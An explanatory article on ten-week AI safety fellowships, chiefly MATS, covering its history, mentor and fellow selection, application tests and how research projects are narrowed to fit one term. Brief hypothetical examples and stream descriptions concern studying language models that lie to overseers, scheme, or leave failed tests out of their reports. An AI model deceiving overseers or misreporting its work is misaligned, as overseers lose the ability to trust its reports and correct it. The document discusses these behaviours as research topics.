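# Ten-week AI safety research fellowships and how project scope is fitted to one term

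## What a ten-week AI safety fellowship is

An AI safety fellowship is a funded, full-time program in which someone new to the field spends about ten weeks on a research project under an experienced researcher. AI safety research aims to prevent serious harm from AI systems, such as those that pursue goals their developers never intended or hide what they are doing from the people checking them. The fellows in each term form a cohort that starts together, shares an office and presents its results at the same closing event. MATS, a nonprofit with offices in Berkeley and London, runs the best documented of these programs. Others, such as the Astra Fellowship in Berkeley, also pair newcomers with mentors. MATS, which stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

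### What a fellow receives

A fellowship mainly offers a mentor, the senior researcher who selects the fellow and guides the project. Many mentors work at AI companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and others work at nonprofits such as Redwood Research. One or more mentors with a shared research agenda make up a stream, and candidates apply to streams much as they would to PhD supervisors. In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants, about 15 percent, and almost half of them were students.

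MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. The median fellow in winter 2023–24 reported two hours of contact a week, and the mean was three. Fellows also get some support from a research manager, a member of the program's staff who checks in with them regularly about progress, plans and obstacles. When MATS piloted the role in autumn 2023, the manager asked each fellow every week how the project was going, what was holding it up and how much computing it needed, then summarized the answers in a report for the mentor. In the next cohort's final survey, which 56 of the 63 fellows completed, the median fellow estimated that these meetings added only ten productive hours over the whole term.

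For autumn 2026, MATS offered a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute, the processor time used to train and run AI models. It also covered housing, meals, travel and a desk in Berkeley or London. For winter 2027, MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month and the compute limit for technical projects to $16,000.

The other fellows matter a good deal. According to MATS, 61 fellows in winter 2023–24 answered a question about which part of the program was most valuable. Of these, 38 percent named mentorship, half of the rest named their peers, and 15 fellows picked no element.

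### Research, training and selection

MATS runs these terms to produce research that reduces the risks from AI, to train researchers, and to identify people whom safety teams can hire and grantmakers can fund. The last two purposes are in its mission statement, which is to find promising people, develop them through hands-on research, and connect them with organizations. MATS has hoped for useful research for just as long. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI, 2022), which started MATS, argued in its call for the second cohort that fellows could directly help their mentors as research assistants.

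One project can serve all three purposes, but the best project for one is often not the best for another. Projects differ in scope, meaning the size of the question, the methods used and the standard of evidence.

A fellowship aimed only at output would have the mentor supply a promising question and a method that already works, and have the fellow carry out the project. The early program leaned toward this approach. SERI wrote that, for the first few months, it was generally more excited about newcomers working on an established mentor's agenda than on their own. A fellow can finish a good paper this way without practicing how to choose a problem.

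Training calls for more room to fail. MATS tries to develop depth (technical command of one specialty), breadth (knowledge of the wider field) and taste (judgment about research direction, including when to give up on a line of work). It's hard to see how a project that was bound to succeed could teach that last skill. Replying to a reader's comment on its retrospective, or review, of the summer 2023 cohort, MATS said it expected more impact from the researchers than from their research. It added that the two goals are sometimes "in tension", since some mentors play down outputs and encourage fellows to change direction often to build taste. Such a fellow might finish the program with better judgment but several abandoned ideas and very little research to present.

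Selection requires work that an outsider can judge by the end of the term and credit to one person. A clean numerical result suits this much better than a half-finished attempt at a hard question, even if the attempt was worth more. This affects fellows who apply for an extension, a further funded period that now lasts six to twelve months, because MATS bases its decision partly on the work they submit during the main term (the initial full-time period).

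The reader in that comment thread defended outputs as a measure, arguing that good original research is decent evidence of a good researcher and doesn't take years to appear. That seems right, though the reader also conceded that a fellow may look impressive because the mentor supplied a ready-made project.

### MATS from 2021 to 2026

MATS began in late 2021, when SERI ran a six-week trial in which the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger mentored every participant. SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes a last phase in which each participant picked an existing piece of research from a list and wrote a clearer and longer version of it, so nobody had to come up with a new question. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy supported the early program with three grants totaling $195,000 and described it as lasting two months.

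According to MATS's *Summer 2022* page, its first full-scale cohort that summer had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, and ran for five weeks online and then eight weeks in Berkeley. The following winter's cohort had a similar format, with 58 fellows and 17 mentors according to MATS's *Winter 2023* page. In summer 2023, MATS had 60 fellows and 15 mentors. A training phase took up most of June, and the eight-week main term ran from 10 July to 1 September.

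MATS lengthened its main term from eight weeks to ten in winter 2023–24, when 63 fellows took part from 8 January to 15 March 2024. Its retrospective gives the number of mentors as 20 in the introduction but later lists 23 by name, so 23 is probably right. Most fellows gained less than two weeks of research time, because MATS dropped the training phase for everyone outside Neel Nanda's stream and instead put a seven-week series of strategy discussions inside the main term. One fellow complained that each discussion took about half a day, including the reading.

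The length then stayed the same for a while. MATS scheduled ten weeks for summer 2024, its *Program Overview* lists ten for winter 2024–25, and summer 2025 was also ten weeks. The summer 2025 cohort was much larger, with 98 fellows and 57 mentors by MATS's count.

MATS introduced twelve-week terms in winter 2026, which its *Frequently Asked Questions* scheduled for 5 January to 27 March. Summer 2026 also had a twelve-week term. The autumn 2026 term returns to ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and winter 2027 will again have twelve. This is MATS's first autumn cohort, and MATS presents it as part of a move from two fellowships a year to three. The autumn term is probably shorter because it has to fit between a summer term that ends in August and a winter term that starts in January, though this is a guess.

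MATS planned its largest cohort to date for summer 2026, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Its page for that term still lists the planned numbers, so the best evidence of the cohort's actual size is the growth in alumni, from the 527 MATS claimed in May 2026 to the 631 it claimed in August. If all 104 additional alumni were summer fellows, MATS fell somewhat short of its plan, but it doesn't explain whom it added. MATS has since launched a separate Residency of 6 to 24 months for ambitious research agendas.

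### The ten weeks, one by one

Streams differ a lot in how they use the time, but most projects go through the same stages. The table below shows when each stage falls in the autumn 2026 term. MATS set the first and last days, and the dates in between are inferred from how MATS and its mentors describe recent terms.

| Week | Autumn 2026 | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 Sep–2 Oct | Arrival, orientation, project pitches and small trials |
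| 2 | 5–9 Oct | Choosing the project and settling its question |
| 3 | 12–16 Oct | Building the dataset and code, getting a first run to work |
| 4–5 | 19–30 Oct | First experiments; research plan due around the end of week 5 |
| 6–9 | 2–27 Nov | Remaining experiments and analysis |
| 10 | 30 Nov–4 Dec | Poster or talk, symposium |

Fellows spend the first two weeks settling in, learning how their mentor likes to work and, as MATS puts it, "refining or rethinking an initial project idea". In the stream that Anthropic's researchers run together, according to MATS, mentors pitch projects at the start, fellows get about a week to try some out, and each fellow has an assigned project from week two. Theory streams can choose projects just as quickly. For summer 2026, MATS listed a mentor in agent foundations (here, the study of when people can justifiably trust an AI system) who aimed to settle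 on a topic by week two at the latest.

Fellows submit a research plan around the middle of the term. It sets out the project's threat model (the way AI might cause harm), its theory of change (the steps by which the project is supposed to reduce that risk), its activities and its outputs. The plan was due halfway through the term in winter 2023–24 and about one month in for winter 2024–25. Most fellows will have started work before either deadline, so the plan often describes a project already under way.

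The term ends with the symposium, where fellows present their projects to each other and to the local AI safety community. In winter 2023–24 it consisted of two days of ten-minute talks. By summer 2025 the cohort was too large for that format, so MATS held ten spotlight talks and a poster session for all the projects on 22 August, the last day of the term.

On the schedule in the table, the main experiments run from week four to week nine. At MATS's standard 40 hours a week, those six weeks make up 240 of the 400 hours in a ten-week term, before subtracting the days spent writing the research plan and attending seminars. A fellow who is still unsure of the question when the research plan is due, and who then needs a week to build the dataset and code, has only three weeks for the main experiments. Fellows who arrive with a project have more time. In winter 2023–24, Nanda's fellows had already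 worked in pairs during a two-week sprint, and the pairs he accepted continued their sprint projects in the main term, so they could expect about eight weeks for their main experiments.

The start-up and closing work takes about four weeks in all, and probably doesn't take much longer in a longer term. If it stays at four weeks, an eight-week term leaves four weeks for experiments and a twelve-week term leaves eight, so lengthening the term by half doubles the time for experiments. A ten-week term leaves six, and changing the research question late would waste a large share of them.

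### How a question can change along the way

A hypothetical fellow arrives wanting to know whether a language model would deceive its overseers, the people or software that check its work. To find out, she would need situations in which the model stood to gain from deceiving someone, varied enough that she could trust the result outside the test, and a way to tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. That is a lot for six weeks, so in week two her mentor sensibly suggests starting with lies she can verify. In week three she has a model answer 300 factual questions, telling it to answer half of them falsely, and labels every answer as true or false. In her week-five research plan she promises a classifier, a small program that sorts the false answers from the true ones. By week nine the classifier gets 56 of the 60 answers she set aside for testing right, or 93 percent, and she titles her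 poster "Detecting deception in language models".

Each step was reasonable when she took it, but the model lied because she told it to. Her 93 percent figure is therefore not evidence for or against a model deceiving its overseers without being told to, which is the question she came to study. Sincerely working on an easier problem in place of the intended one is called problem substitution. It is hard to catch because she still thinks she is studying deception, and her mentor may think so too.

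Every ten-week project has to narrow its question, which is different from replacing the problem with another one. If she had called the poster "Telling instructed lies from true answers" and explained what further work would connect those lies to unprompted ones, she would only have narrowed the project's scope.

Studying lie detection for its own sake is also fine. Fellows from the winter 2022–23 cohort co-wrote *How to Catch an AI Liar*, which MATS lists among that cohort's publications. Their lie detector works by asking a model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and running a simple statistical classifier on the answers. The team trained it on one model prompted to lie about facts, then measured how well it detected lies in other models and other kinds of lie, including some that arose in sales scenarios.

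## Who chooses the project

Most real fellows have less narrowing to do after they arrive than the hypothetical fellow who came to study deception, because other people have already made many of the choices. At MATS, the program picks the mentors and decides how many fellows each can take. The mentors then describe their streams and test the applicants, and in most streams the project is chosen last.

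MATS's staff aren't experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on advisors to judge mentors, on mentors to judge fellows, and often on fellows to pick the specific project. Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd call this a "chain of trust" in *MATS mentor selection*. By the time a fellow picks, the earlier choices have ruled out most of the projects she might have wanted to do.

### Mentors and places

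For winter 2023–24, would-be mentors filled in a form and MATS's executives reviewed it. They mainly considered six things:

- how much the research agenda was likely to reduce catastrophic risk from AI
- what trusted experts thought of the person and the agenda
- the agenda's "exploration value"
- the person's experience of research and mentoring
- what the person would do without MATS's support
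- how supporting the person would affect the wider field

Exploration value is what the field could gain from trying an unproven agenda, including the chance that it changes how researchers approach the whole problem. MATS wanted a varied set of agendas because it expected some to fail. It also worried about its influence, since it was adding about 60 fellows to a field of roughly 500 technical researchers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, featured in 52 percent of that cohort's closing talks, and MATS planned to reduce that share.

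None of the six criteria covers whether an agenda divides into pieces that a newcomer can finish in ten weeks. MATS can therefore back a mentor for an adventurous agenda and still get cautious projects, because the mentor decides which parts to offer.

MATS couldn't fund all the fellows its mentors wanted that winter, so it gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow seemed most valuable, up to a limit the mentor had set. An experienced mentor might get four places before a newer one got any, but a newer mentor's first fellow could also be more valuable than an experienced mentor's eighth.

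The process for winter 2024–25 was more formal. According to Filan and Kidd, 87 people applied to be mentors and requested a total of 223 fellows, when MATS expected to take 80. Twelve advisors from AI companies, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the applications, and the median application had four reviewers. MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, then added some rated between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. Including lower-rated applicants helps unusual agendas, because an average favors work that several advisors already like.

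The application form for mentors asked what projects they might supervise, so many possible projects were written down before the mentors chose any fellows. MATS expected the median fellow to share a mentor with two others, compared with one other in summer 2024. A mentor with three fellows can divide a larger question among them, but has less time for each.

Outsiders can't easily check the first step in this process. One reader of the post objected that general facts about the advisors, such as some having worked at leading AI companies, weren't enough to earn trust, and asked MATS to publish their names. MATS had said that it couldn't share individual advisors' opinions of particular applicants, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out naming the advisors.

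### What the tests select for

Applicants choose among the resulting streams, and their odds of acceptance depend heavily on which ones they pick. In winter 2023–24, the overall acceptance rate was 15 percent, but rates for individual mentors ranged from 2.6 to 33 percent. MATS now says it selects about 4–7 percent of applicants overall.

For winter 2027, MATS applicants first completed a general application. Those on the Empirical track, which covers experimental work, then took one or two central tests of research taste and technical skill. Applicants who advanced ranked the streams they wanted and answered each stream's own questions, and a few streams could ask for a longer research proposal. Mentors rank the applicants, often after interviews and work tests, and MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants to streams.

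Applicants first bring in their own research ideas when they answer questions from particular streams. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) explained that applicants either devise a project while applying or discuss one with the mentor after acceptance. yeedrag spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application, 13 of them on stream questions.

A fellow who joined the OpenAI safety team's stream for autumn 2026 gives more detail in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. In the research-taste test, applicants read a fictional AI scenario, proposed hypotheses and decided the order in which to investigate them. The fellow also answered 14 questions for nine streams, writing about 4,500 words in about a week, and eight of the streams rejected the fellow. The most common question was about a research direction the applicant found interesting. In the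 OpenAI essay, the fellow specified which models to run, which evaluations to use and how intermediate results would change the plan, and thought this essay had won the interview.

That kind of answer is much easier to write when the models and measurements for the problem already exist. An applicant with a vaguer and more important question has to make it sound feasible in about 320 words, the average length of the fellow's answers. This is a fairly weak filter on problems, since nobody has to carry out the proposal, and the fellow also advised applicants to avoid obvious follow-ups to published papers. But it probably discourages people from raising questions they can't yet turn into an experiment.

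Matching can move a fellow further from the question she had in mind. *Stream–applicant matching*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data for summer 2026, counts 108 people who accepted an offer. Sixty-six joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked lower, and 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. The analysis wasn't issued under MATS's name, so the figures need some caution. If they are right, most of the cohort worked within an agenda that wasn't their stated first choice.

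The tests are also a noisy way to pick people. MATS presented its central tests for autumn 2026 as measures of the skills that best predict success. A companion analysis, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), also unsigned, compared application data from earlier cohorts with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. All the application data together explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Scores on the general coding test that many streams used predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to the later ratings. This may be partly because mentors had already turned away most of the weak coders, leaving little difference in scores among the people they rated. Still, a mentor takes a considerable risk by relying on a short test to find someone who can handle a large, uncertain project, and offering a smaller project is one way to limit that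 risk.

### Neel Nanda's sprint

Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tests applicants by having them do research. For winter 2023–24, he asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem. He accepted 30 people into a month of online training that ended with a two-week sprint, and 10 of them advanced to the main term, mostly based on their sprint work.

The current version is longer and more selective. In the round for winter 2026, applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, plus up to two hours on a summary. MATS also lists the test as 12 hours long. About 32 people then entered a five-week online phase, which began with three part-time weeks of preparation and ended with a full-time sprint in pairs. Nanda planned to take about eight of them into the main term. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026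 Applications Open!* (2025) announced the same arrangement for the following round, with the online phase from 2 February to 6 March 2026.

A project has to produce good results in about 12 hours and again in two weeks. An applicant whose question needs a month of data collection before the first result will struggle at both stages, however good they are. The successful pairs in winter 2023–24 kept their sprint projects, so the sprint determined both which ten people were chosen and which problems they worked on.

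This point shouldn't be overstated, because an applicant can take a small part of a large question. Nanda also looks for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it, so a project can succeed without a positive result. Choosing an interesting problem counts in an applicant's favor too. In the winter 2026 round, fellows had more than nine weeks between the end of the sprint and the start of the main term, which gave them some time to find a better problem.

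Nanda's interests also limit the choice. He gives applicants a long list of suggested problems and is more excited by work that matches his interests. By August 2025 he had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a model, and preferred studying its high-level behavior or putting interpretability to practical use. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes his approach as working out what the field needs before AI reaches human level, then choosing the problems that can be "tractably studied on today's models". An applicant whose question depends on systems that don't exist yet would have to find a version that works on current ones.

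Five people who took part only in the online phase for summer 2025 found MATS mentors other than Nanda as a result. For summer 2026, Arthur Conmy, another interpretability mentor, planned to interview sprint participants whom Nanda couldn't take.

### From assigned projects to the fellow's own

After a fellow joins a stream, the mentor may assign a project, offer a list of projects, develop one with the fellow or ask the fellow to propose one. When MATS surveyed the winter 2023–24 cohort, mentors most commonly helped "shape" their fellows' research. Some had more control, assigning a topic or offering several to choose from.

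The streams that MATS advertised for autumn 2026 cover the whole range of arrangements for choosing a project. The table gives one or two examples of each, with the mentor time advertised for each stream.

| Stream | How the fellow gets a project | Scheduled mentor time |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive cybersecurity benchmarks | Mentors assign the direction, and the fellow chooses the tactics | 1 hour a week |
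| Science of scheming (AI systems that hide their aims from overseers) | Mentors set the overall direction | 1 hour a week |
| Physical defenses against engineered pathogens | Mentors offer a short list | 30–60 minutes a week |
| Anthropic | Mentors and fellows pitch projects, then fellows try some out and state preferences | Weekly project meeting |
| Alignment Research Center (ARC), a theory nonprofit | Mentor and fellow decide together | At least 1 hour a week, often 2–3 |
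| AI applied to biosecurity | Fellow proposes a project and the mentor has to agree | Two 30-minute meetings a week |

Mentors can assign a research direction and still leave much of the project's scope open. The mentors for the project on scheming told applicants that it would follow a research agenda they had already published, but that they didn't yet know exactly what it would look like in September. It could mean measuring how often a model acts to please its overseers instead of doing what its developers intended, or training a small model to scheme so that researchers can study it. These two projects would take very different amounts of work.

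Even the stream in the table that gives fellows the most freedom has limits. The biosecurity mentor welcomes ideas he hasn't thought of, but wants to make sure the project is useful and viable. He suggests that fellows can explore several ideas in the first week, if they need to, before picking one. In practice, a mentor who can refuse a project has a large say in its size.

In a summer 2026 stream on AI control, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems that people can't fully trust, the mentor would propose several projects and also let fellows pitch their own. Given that choice, a newcomer with ten or twelve weeks is usually wise to take one of the proposed projects, because someone experienced has already thought about whether it can work.

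In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch competing projects to fellows. In summer 2026, when it was called the megastream, it was due to include pitches from dozens of researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere. Whoever pitches a project becomes its primary mentor and has the main say over its key milestones. The trial week lets fellows find out that a project is unworkable before they commit to it, which could save them a month. It also favors projects that show some promise within five days.

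### How the source of a project changes its scope

A mentor who supplies the project can pursue a question far too large for one fellow by dividing it among several. Suppose the fellow with the lie detector had joined a team whose mentor was studying whether models deceive their overseers. A second fellow might have built situations in which a model benefits from lying without being told to, while a third worked on telling lies from mistakes. Her classifier would have been one part of a serious attempt at the original question, and the mentor would have known what the other fellows needed from it. She could have done the same ten weeks of work without replacing that question.

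Giving a fellow one part of a larger project only works if someone is doing the other parts and will still be there to put them together. Some streams are set up for this. MATS says that mentors in the Anthropic stream share infrastructure and often supervise projects together, and that fellows frequently get funding and mentorship afterward to finish. A typical ARC fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

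Mentors also have reasons to keep fellows away from their most important work. A fellow may turn out to be slow, or may leave after ten weeks with the code half finished. Mentors take less risk by handing out a side project that interests them but that they have no time for. They lose little if it fails and may get a paper if it succeeds. But nobody was waiting for the result, and the project may share a subject with the mentor's agenda without answering anything the agenda depends on.

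It is hard to tell how common this is. In MATS's winter 2023–24 survey, 95 percent of mentors said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. This could mean that fellows were working on something separate, but teaching a newcomer also slows down a shared project at first. Mentors also often named progress on their particular projects as a benefit of mentoring, so at least some fellows were doing work that their mentors needed.

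Who chooses the project may depend on the mentor's career stage. A fellow from summer 2023 wrote *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* after seeing how much people's experiences varied. The fellow's rough impression was that junior mentors more often wanted collaborators to help develop their research, while senior mentors with established agendas tended to want either engineers to carry out experiments or people who could find their own direction. One mentor who replied described himself as among the most junior at MATS. He wanted fellows to join existing projects or start new ones close to his own thinking, and would hand over engineering work only to someone who asked for it.

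When the fellow supplies the project, she can pursue the question she cares about and practice choosing one. But she has to judge its size with little experience, and doing so takes up part of the term. The same account describes fellows who wavered at the start because they expected direction from mentors who wanted them to find their own. Others were given a project and wanted more freedom. Some of this was poor communication that a conversation before the term could have prevented.

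People disagree about whether newcomers tend to be too ambitious or not ambitious enough. One commenter on that post argued that undergraduates and new PhD students overvalue hard, ambitious projects. He recommended easy ones that teach something and add a little to the field, such as repeating a published experiment and analyzing more carefully what happens when the model's design changes. On this view, a mentor who suggests an easy project is helping the fellow. Another commenter thought that new PhD students at top computer science departments have the opposite problem, because they needed a quick, straightforward paper to get in. He agreed, however, that many early MATS fellows had been too ambitious. If so, fellows need some of the narrowing that mentors do.

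### How much time mentors have

Fellows make most of the daily decisions about scope without their mentor, no matter who chose the project. In winter 2023–24, median contact time was two hours a week, which is 20 hours over a ten-week term, or 5 percent of a fellow's 400 working hours. Two hours can be enough to change direction if the mentor knows what happened that week, but it leaves little time to explain the reasons for a whole research agenda, especially when some of it is spent fixing code.

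Mentors also differ in how they meet with fellows. Nanda gives each pair of fellows an hour and a half a week. MATS described Conmy's regular hour for summer 2026 as a group meeting, with fairly frequent unscheduled conversations as well. Conmy said he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to work quickly from scratch. A mentor who steers the project may notice early when the research question drifts, but the fellow gets less practice at noticing this alone.

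It is harder to notice a project drifting when the mentor is remote. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes* is a summer 2023 fellow's account of working with a mentor on another continent. The fellow guessed that the team still got more mentoring time than the bottom quarter of the cohort, since some mentors who lived nearby almost never came to the office. But working remotely made it easier to hide a lack of progress. The fellow regretted that the team had treated the mentor as a boss who needed reports, instead of bringing him their doubts about the project and working through them together.

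## How a question is cut to fit the weeks

MATS leaves most of the narrowing to fellows and their mentors. In January 2026, it suggested that people looking for "tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers" might want to reconsider applying. But it wants projects in its autumn 2026 Empirical track to produce "concrete artifacts" by the end of the program, such as papers, sets of tests for models, software tools or technical reports. A fellow therefore has ten weeks to turn part of an open question into such an artifact.

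### Methods for narrowing a project

Dane Sherburn, a former MATS fellow, chooses between projects using the eleven questions in *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*. Several of them are about time, and combined with advice from other fellows, they make a workable method for reducing a project's scope.

A sensible start is to list everything the project needs before it can produce a first result. Sherburn asks whether a project needs datasets, large models, computing power or money, how likely he is to get them, and how long that will take. The hypothetical fellow studying deception could write the code to run a model and save its answers in a few days. It would be much harder to design situations in which the model benefits from lying, and to find a way to tell a lie from a mistake. Those tasks would probably delay her, so she should work on them first.

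She also needs to find the earliest result that could change her mind. To judge relevance, Sherburn imagines the possible results and asks whether any would change what he believes about his research question, or whether he already knows what he is likely to find. He also asks whether he will know within the first week, or even the first day, if things are working.

Her lie detector did well on feedback but would have failed on relevance. In week two, she could have imagined the detector scoring 93 percent, then 55 percent, and noticed that neither score would answer her original question. This check takes about ten minutes and is probably the best protection on Sherburn's list against problem substitution.

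The list begins with a broader question, whether he can tell himself a believable story in which the project reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe. He sometimes also estimates the reduction in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. One reader of the post doubted that a solo project would often be worth more than one microdoom, and another asked for an example of a believable story. A newcomer can answer the relevance question more easily, because she only needs to know what her own experiment could show.

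Fellows can get a first result sooner by reusing existing models and code. Sherburn asks whether a project would need a lot of fine-tuning (further training on new data), and whether he could do something similar without it. He thinks this can make experiments 10 to 100 times faster, which would cut a 40-hour experiment to four hours or less. Fellows can also draw on other people's work. Boyd Kane's *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), an account from the winter 2026 cohort, describes people getting unpublished datasets from friends at other institutions. Kane also avoided two dead ends because he learned in casual conversation that other researchers were already pursuing the same ideas.

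A project also needs a date for stopping or changing course. Sherburn asks how long the work would take, whether he is willing to spend that long on it, and how easily he could leave if it failed or something better came along. Some mentors set the date themselves. In a London theory stream described in MATS's *Stream overview*, fellows try several problems, and the mentor expects them to be working almost entirely on one by the third week.

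Kane and his teammate in the Team Shard stream spent about five of their twelve weeks exploring ideas and running small experiments to see which ones might work, while most teams, as far as he could tell, took two weeks at most. That left them seven weeks for the project itself, including the poster. Their work on detecting misaligned models was still selected as one of the cohort's eight spotlight talks (MATS, 2026). One success doesn't show that five weeks is a good length for exploration, and Team Shard's mentors put unusual effort into finding ideas. But the fellows ran experiments throughout those weeks, so they were also learning how to do the eventual project.

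The last precaution is to plan a smaller result that will still be useful if the main one fails. *How (not) to choose a research project*, by Garrett, Chu and Johannes, advises newcomers to work on a concrete part of a larger problem and to choose experiments that will be informative even if the hypothesis is wrong. It also recommends experiments that produce a lot of information over those that produce a single number or a yes-or-no answer. If the fellow studying deception had built 50 situations in which a model gains by lying, other researchers could have used them even if no model ever lied. Her lie detector was also a safe result, but it addressed a different question, and a fallback like that makes it easy to drop the original problem without noticing.

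### Three projects in three weeks

Garrett, Chu and Johannes, fellows in MATS's second cohort, learned much of this by choosing badly. Their mentor, the alignment researcher John Wentworth, had his fellows spend the first week choosing projects. When the three reviewed their progress after three weeks, they had dropped two projects and were starting a third.

They began by looking for the single most important problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They wrote "Alignment" at the top of a whiteboard, drew arrows down to each problem that makes it hard, then did the same for each of those problems. Each person made a tree alone, then they merged the trees and looked for recurring problems. One was that nobody had an exact definition of concepts such as agency, optimization or value, so they set out to find a general method for turning an intuitive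 concept into a mathematical one. They planned to test it by having people apply it to simple concepts such as roundness.

They gave this up after reading a probability textbook and talking to Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. Their second idea was to combine two existing theories of reasoning under uncertainty into a better version of information theory, the mathematics of how much you can learn from an observation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, asked them for a concrete example of how this would solve alignment. They didn't have a good one, so they dropped that too.

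The third project was much more concrete. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results, seems to make language models more agentic, meaning more inclined to pursue goals. The three fellows planned to compare a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before and after this training. They hoped to see how localized the changes were and what kinds of computation make a model agentic.

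Garrett and colleagues concluded that their first two projects were not tested enough against reality. Most of the evidence would have come from people trying out the method, which would have made it hard to notice that the work was going wrong. They also decided that a newcomer can't identify the most important problem before doing any research. They thought it would have been better to list several very important problems and take whichever one they had a clever way to study. They regretted building their tree without first checking where existing research had got stuck.

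The fellows had also misread their mentor's praise. When Wentworth called the first project the best he had heard yet, they were excited and took him to mean that it was good. He was comparing it with other proposals, and they explain in a footnote that it was among the first he had looked at in that cohort and that the others were even worse.

A commenter doubted that the third project would work either. Reinforcement learning also changes a model's skills and goals, and some changes to the weights are just noise, so the fellows would need to tell which changes had to do with agency. The commenter suggested several extra experiments to separate these effects. One was to train an already agentic model for a new goal that needed no new skills, which would show what a change of goal looks like. But doing all of this properly would be a whole research agenda, so the commenter recommended looking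 for a simpler version in a much smaller model.

One fellow replied that they had considered such experiments. They planned to restore groups of the model's components to their original values and watch how its behavior changed, for example in its chess moves. The fellow agreed to try the easy version first, but worried that a very small network wouldn't be capable enough to show much agency.

The commenter seems right about the main difficulty. If restoring some components makes a model play worse chess, the model may have become less agentic or just less skilled, and the fellows can't tell which from the moves alone. In Sherburn's terms, they had fixed the feedback problem but not yet the relevance problem. Still, the two abandoned projects had taken three weeks at most, and the fellows could have avoided losing some of that time by asking an outsider for a blunt opinion in the first few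 days.

### One question, three cuts

Suppose a fellow wants to know whether AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, tell users when part of a task has failed. Her ideal study covers 12 models and four kinds of work: programming, data analysis, web research and document editing. She wants 100 tasks of each kind per model, or 4,800 runs in total. If she needs five minutes to check each record for an unreported failure, the checking alone will take 400 hours, which is the entire ten-week term at 40 hours a week.

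She could first use fewer models. With two, she has 800 records to read, which takes about 67 hours. Her question stays the same, but her answer covers fewer systems. This cut would replace the question only if she mainly wanted to compare models. For example, she could learn very little from two models about whether more capable models hide failures more often.

Using smaller models is riskier than using fewer because, as Garrett and colleagues noted, a weak model may not show the behavior at all. It may leave out a failed step because it has lost track of a long task, which has little to do with whether a better model would report that step.

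She could also narrow her claim to programming tasks in which the agent has seen a test fail. That leaves 200 records and about 17 hours of reading, and she has to build only one set of tasks instead of the four she had planned. An agent that leaves a failed test out of its report is still doing what she wanted to study. She does lose some generality, because agents may be more open about failed tests, which a user can easily rerun, than about weak web research. So she should title her poster "Do coding agents report failed tests?" and leave the other kinds of work for later.

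A proxy measure, something easier to measure that stands in for what she cares about, would be quicker still. She could write 500 multiple-choice questions about what an agent should do after a test fails. The models would answer them all in an afternoon, and a program could mark the answers. But suppose one model picks the honest answer 96 percent of the time and mentions the failure in only 60 of its 100 real tasks. The questionnaire would have replaced her question, whether the model discloses failures, with whether it can recognize that it should.

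She could justify using the proxy by showing that it predicts real behavior. For example, she could give the agents ten different sets of instructions and see whether the sets that raise questionnaire scores also make agents report more failures. But she would need to build the real programming tasks for that, and once she had them, she might as well spend the 17 hours reading the results.

Researchers can't avoid proxies. Even an agent's final report is an imperfect guide to what, if anything, it was trying to hide. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* includes proxy tasks to measure progress, and the team also tries to choose problems that matter directly for advanced AI going well. Starting from the problem lets a researcher notice when progress on a proxy stops helping with it. A fellow who starts from a convenient questionnaire can't do this, because they have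 no problem to check it against.

The order of the cuts matters too. In this example, the first two cuts reduce the reading from 400 hours to 17 without changing the question. A fellow who switches to the questionnaire first may never find out that she had time for the real tasks.

### The research plan

MATS makes fellows put these choices in writing. For summer 2024, its *Research Plan* (2024) set a length of two to five pages and a deadline of 19 July, and estimated that the plan would take five to eight hours. Fellows had to cover the threat model, theory of change, activities and outputs, as well as the main ways the project might fail, why they had chosen it, and what they might do afterward if it succeeded.

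MATS modeled the plan on an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that many fellows hoped would pay for their next few months of research. Graders marked the plan out of 100. The table shows how the points were divided and how each part probably affects a project's size.

| Part of the plan | Points | What graders looked for | Likely effect on scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | 20 | An explanation of how much the work could reduce the risk, how feasible that is, and how neglected the approach is | Keeps the larger problem in view |
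| Theory of change | 40 | A reasonable account of how the work reduces the risk, with its assumptions, possible failures and dangers | Protects the original question |
| Activities and outputs | 40 | Specific experiments and products that fit the time and resources, with a timeline | Rewards a smaller question |

The theory of change offers the most protection, because graders must judge whether the proposed work would plausibly affect the risk. Fellows also had to state their key assumptions. The fellow with the questionnaire would have to state her assumption that models do what they say an agent should do, and a grader or mentor could challenge it at once.

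A 500-question test scores well on activities and outputs, though. Graders asked whether the experiments were specific and measurable, whether there was enough time, mentorship and computing power, and whether the plan had dates. The test could also earn most of the points for the threat model, since she can explain why unreported failures are dangerous. If a grader took 15 points off her theory of change and none elsewhere, she would still get 85.

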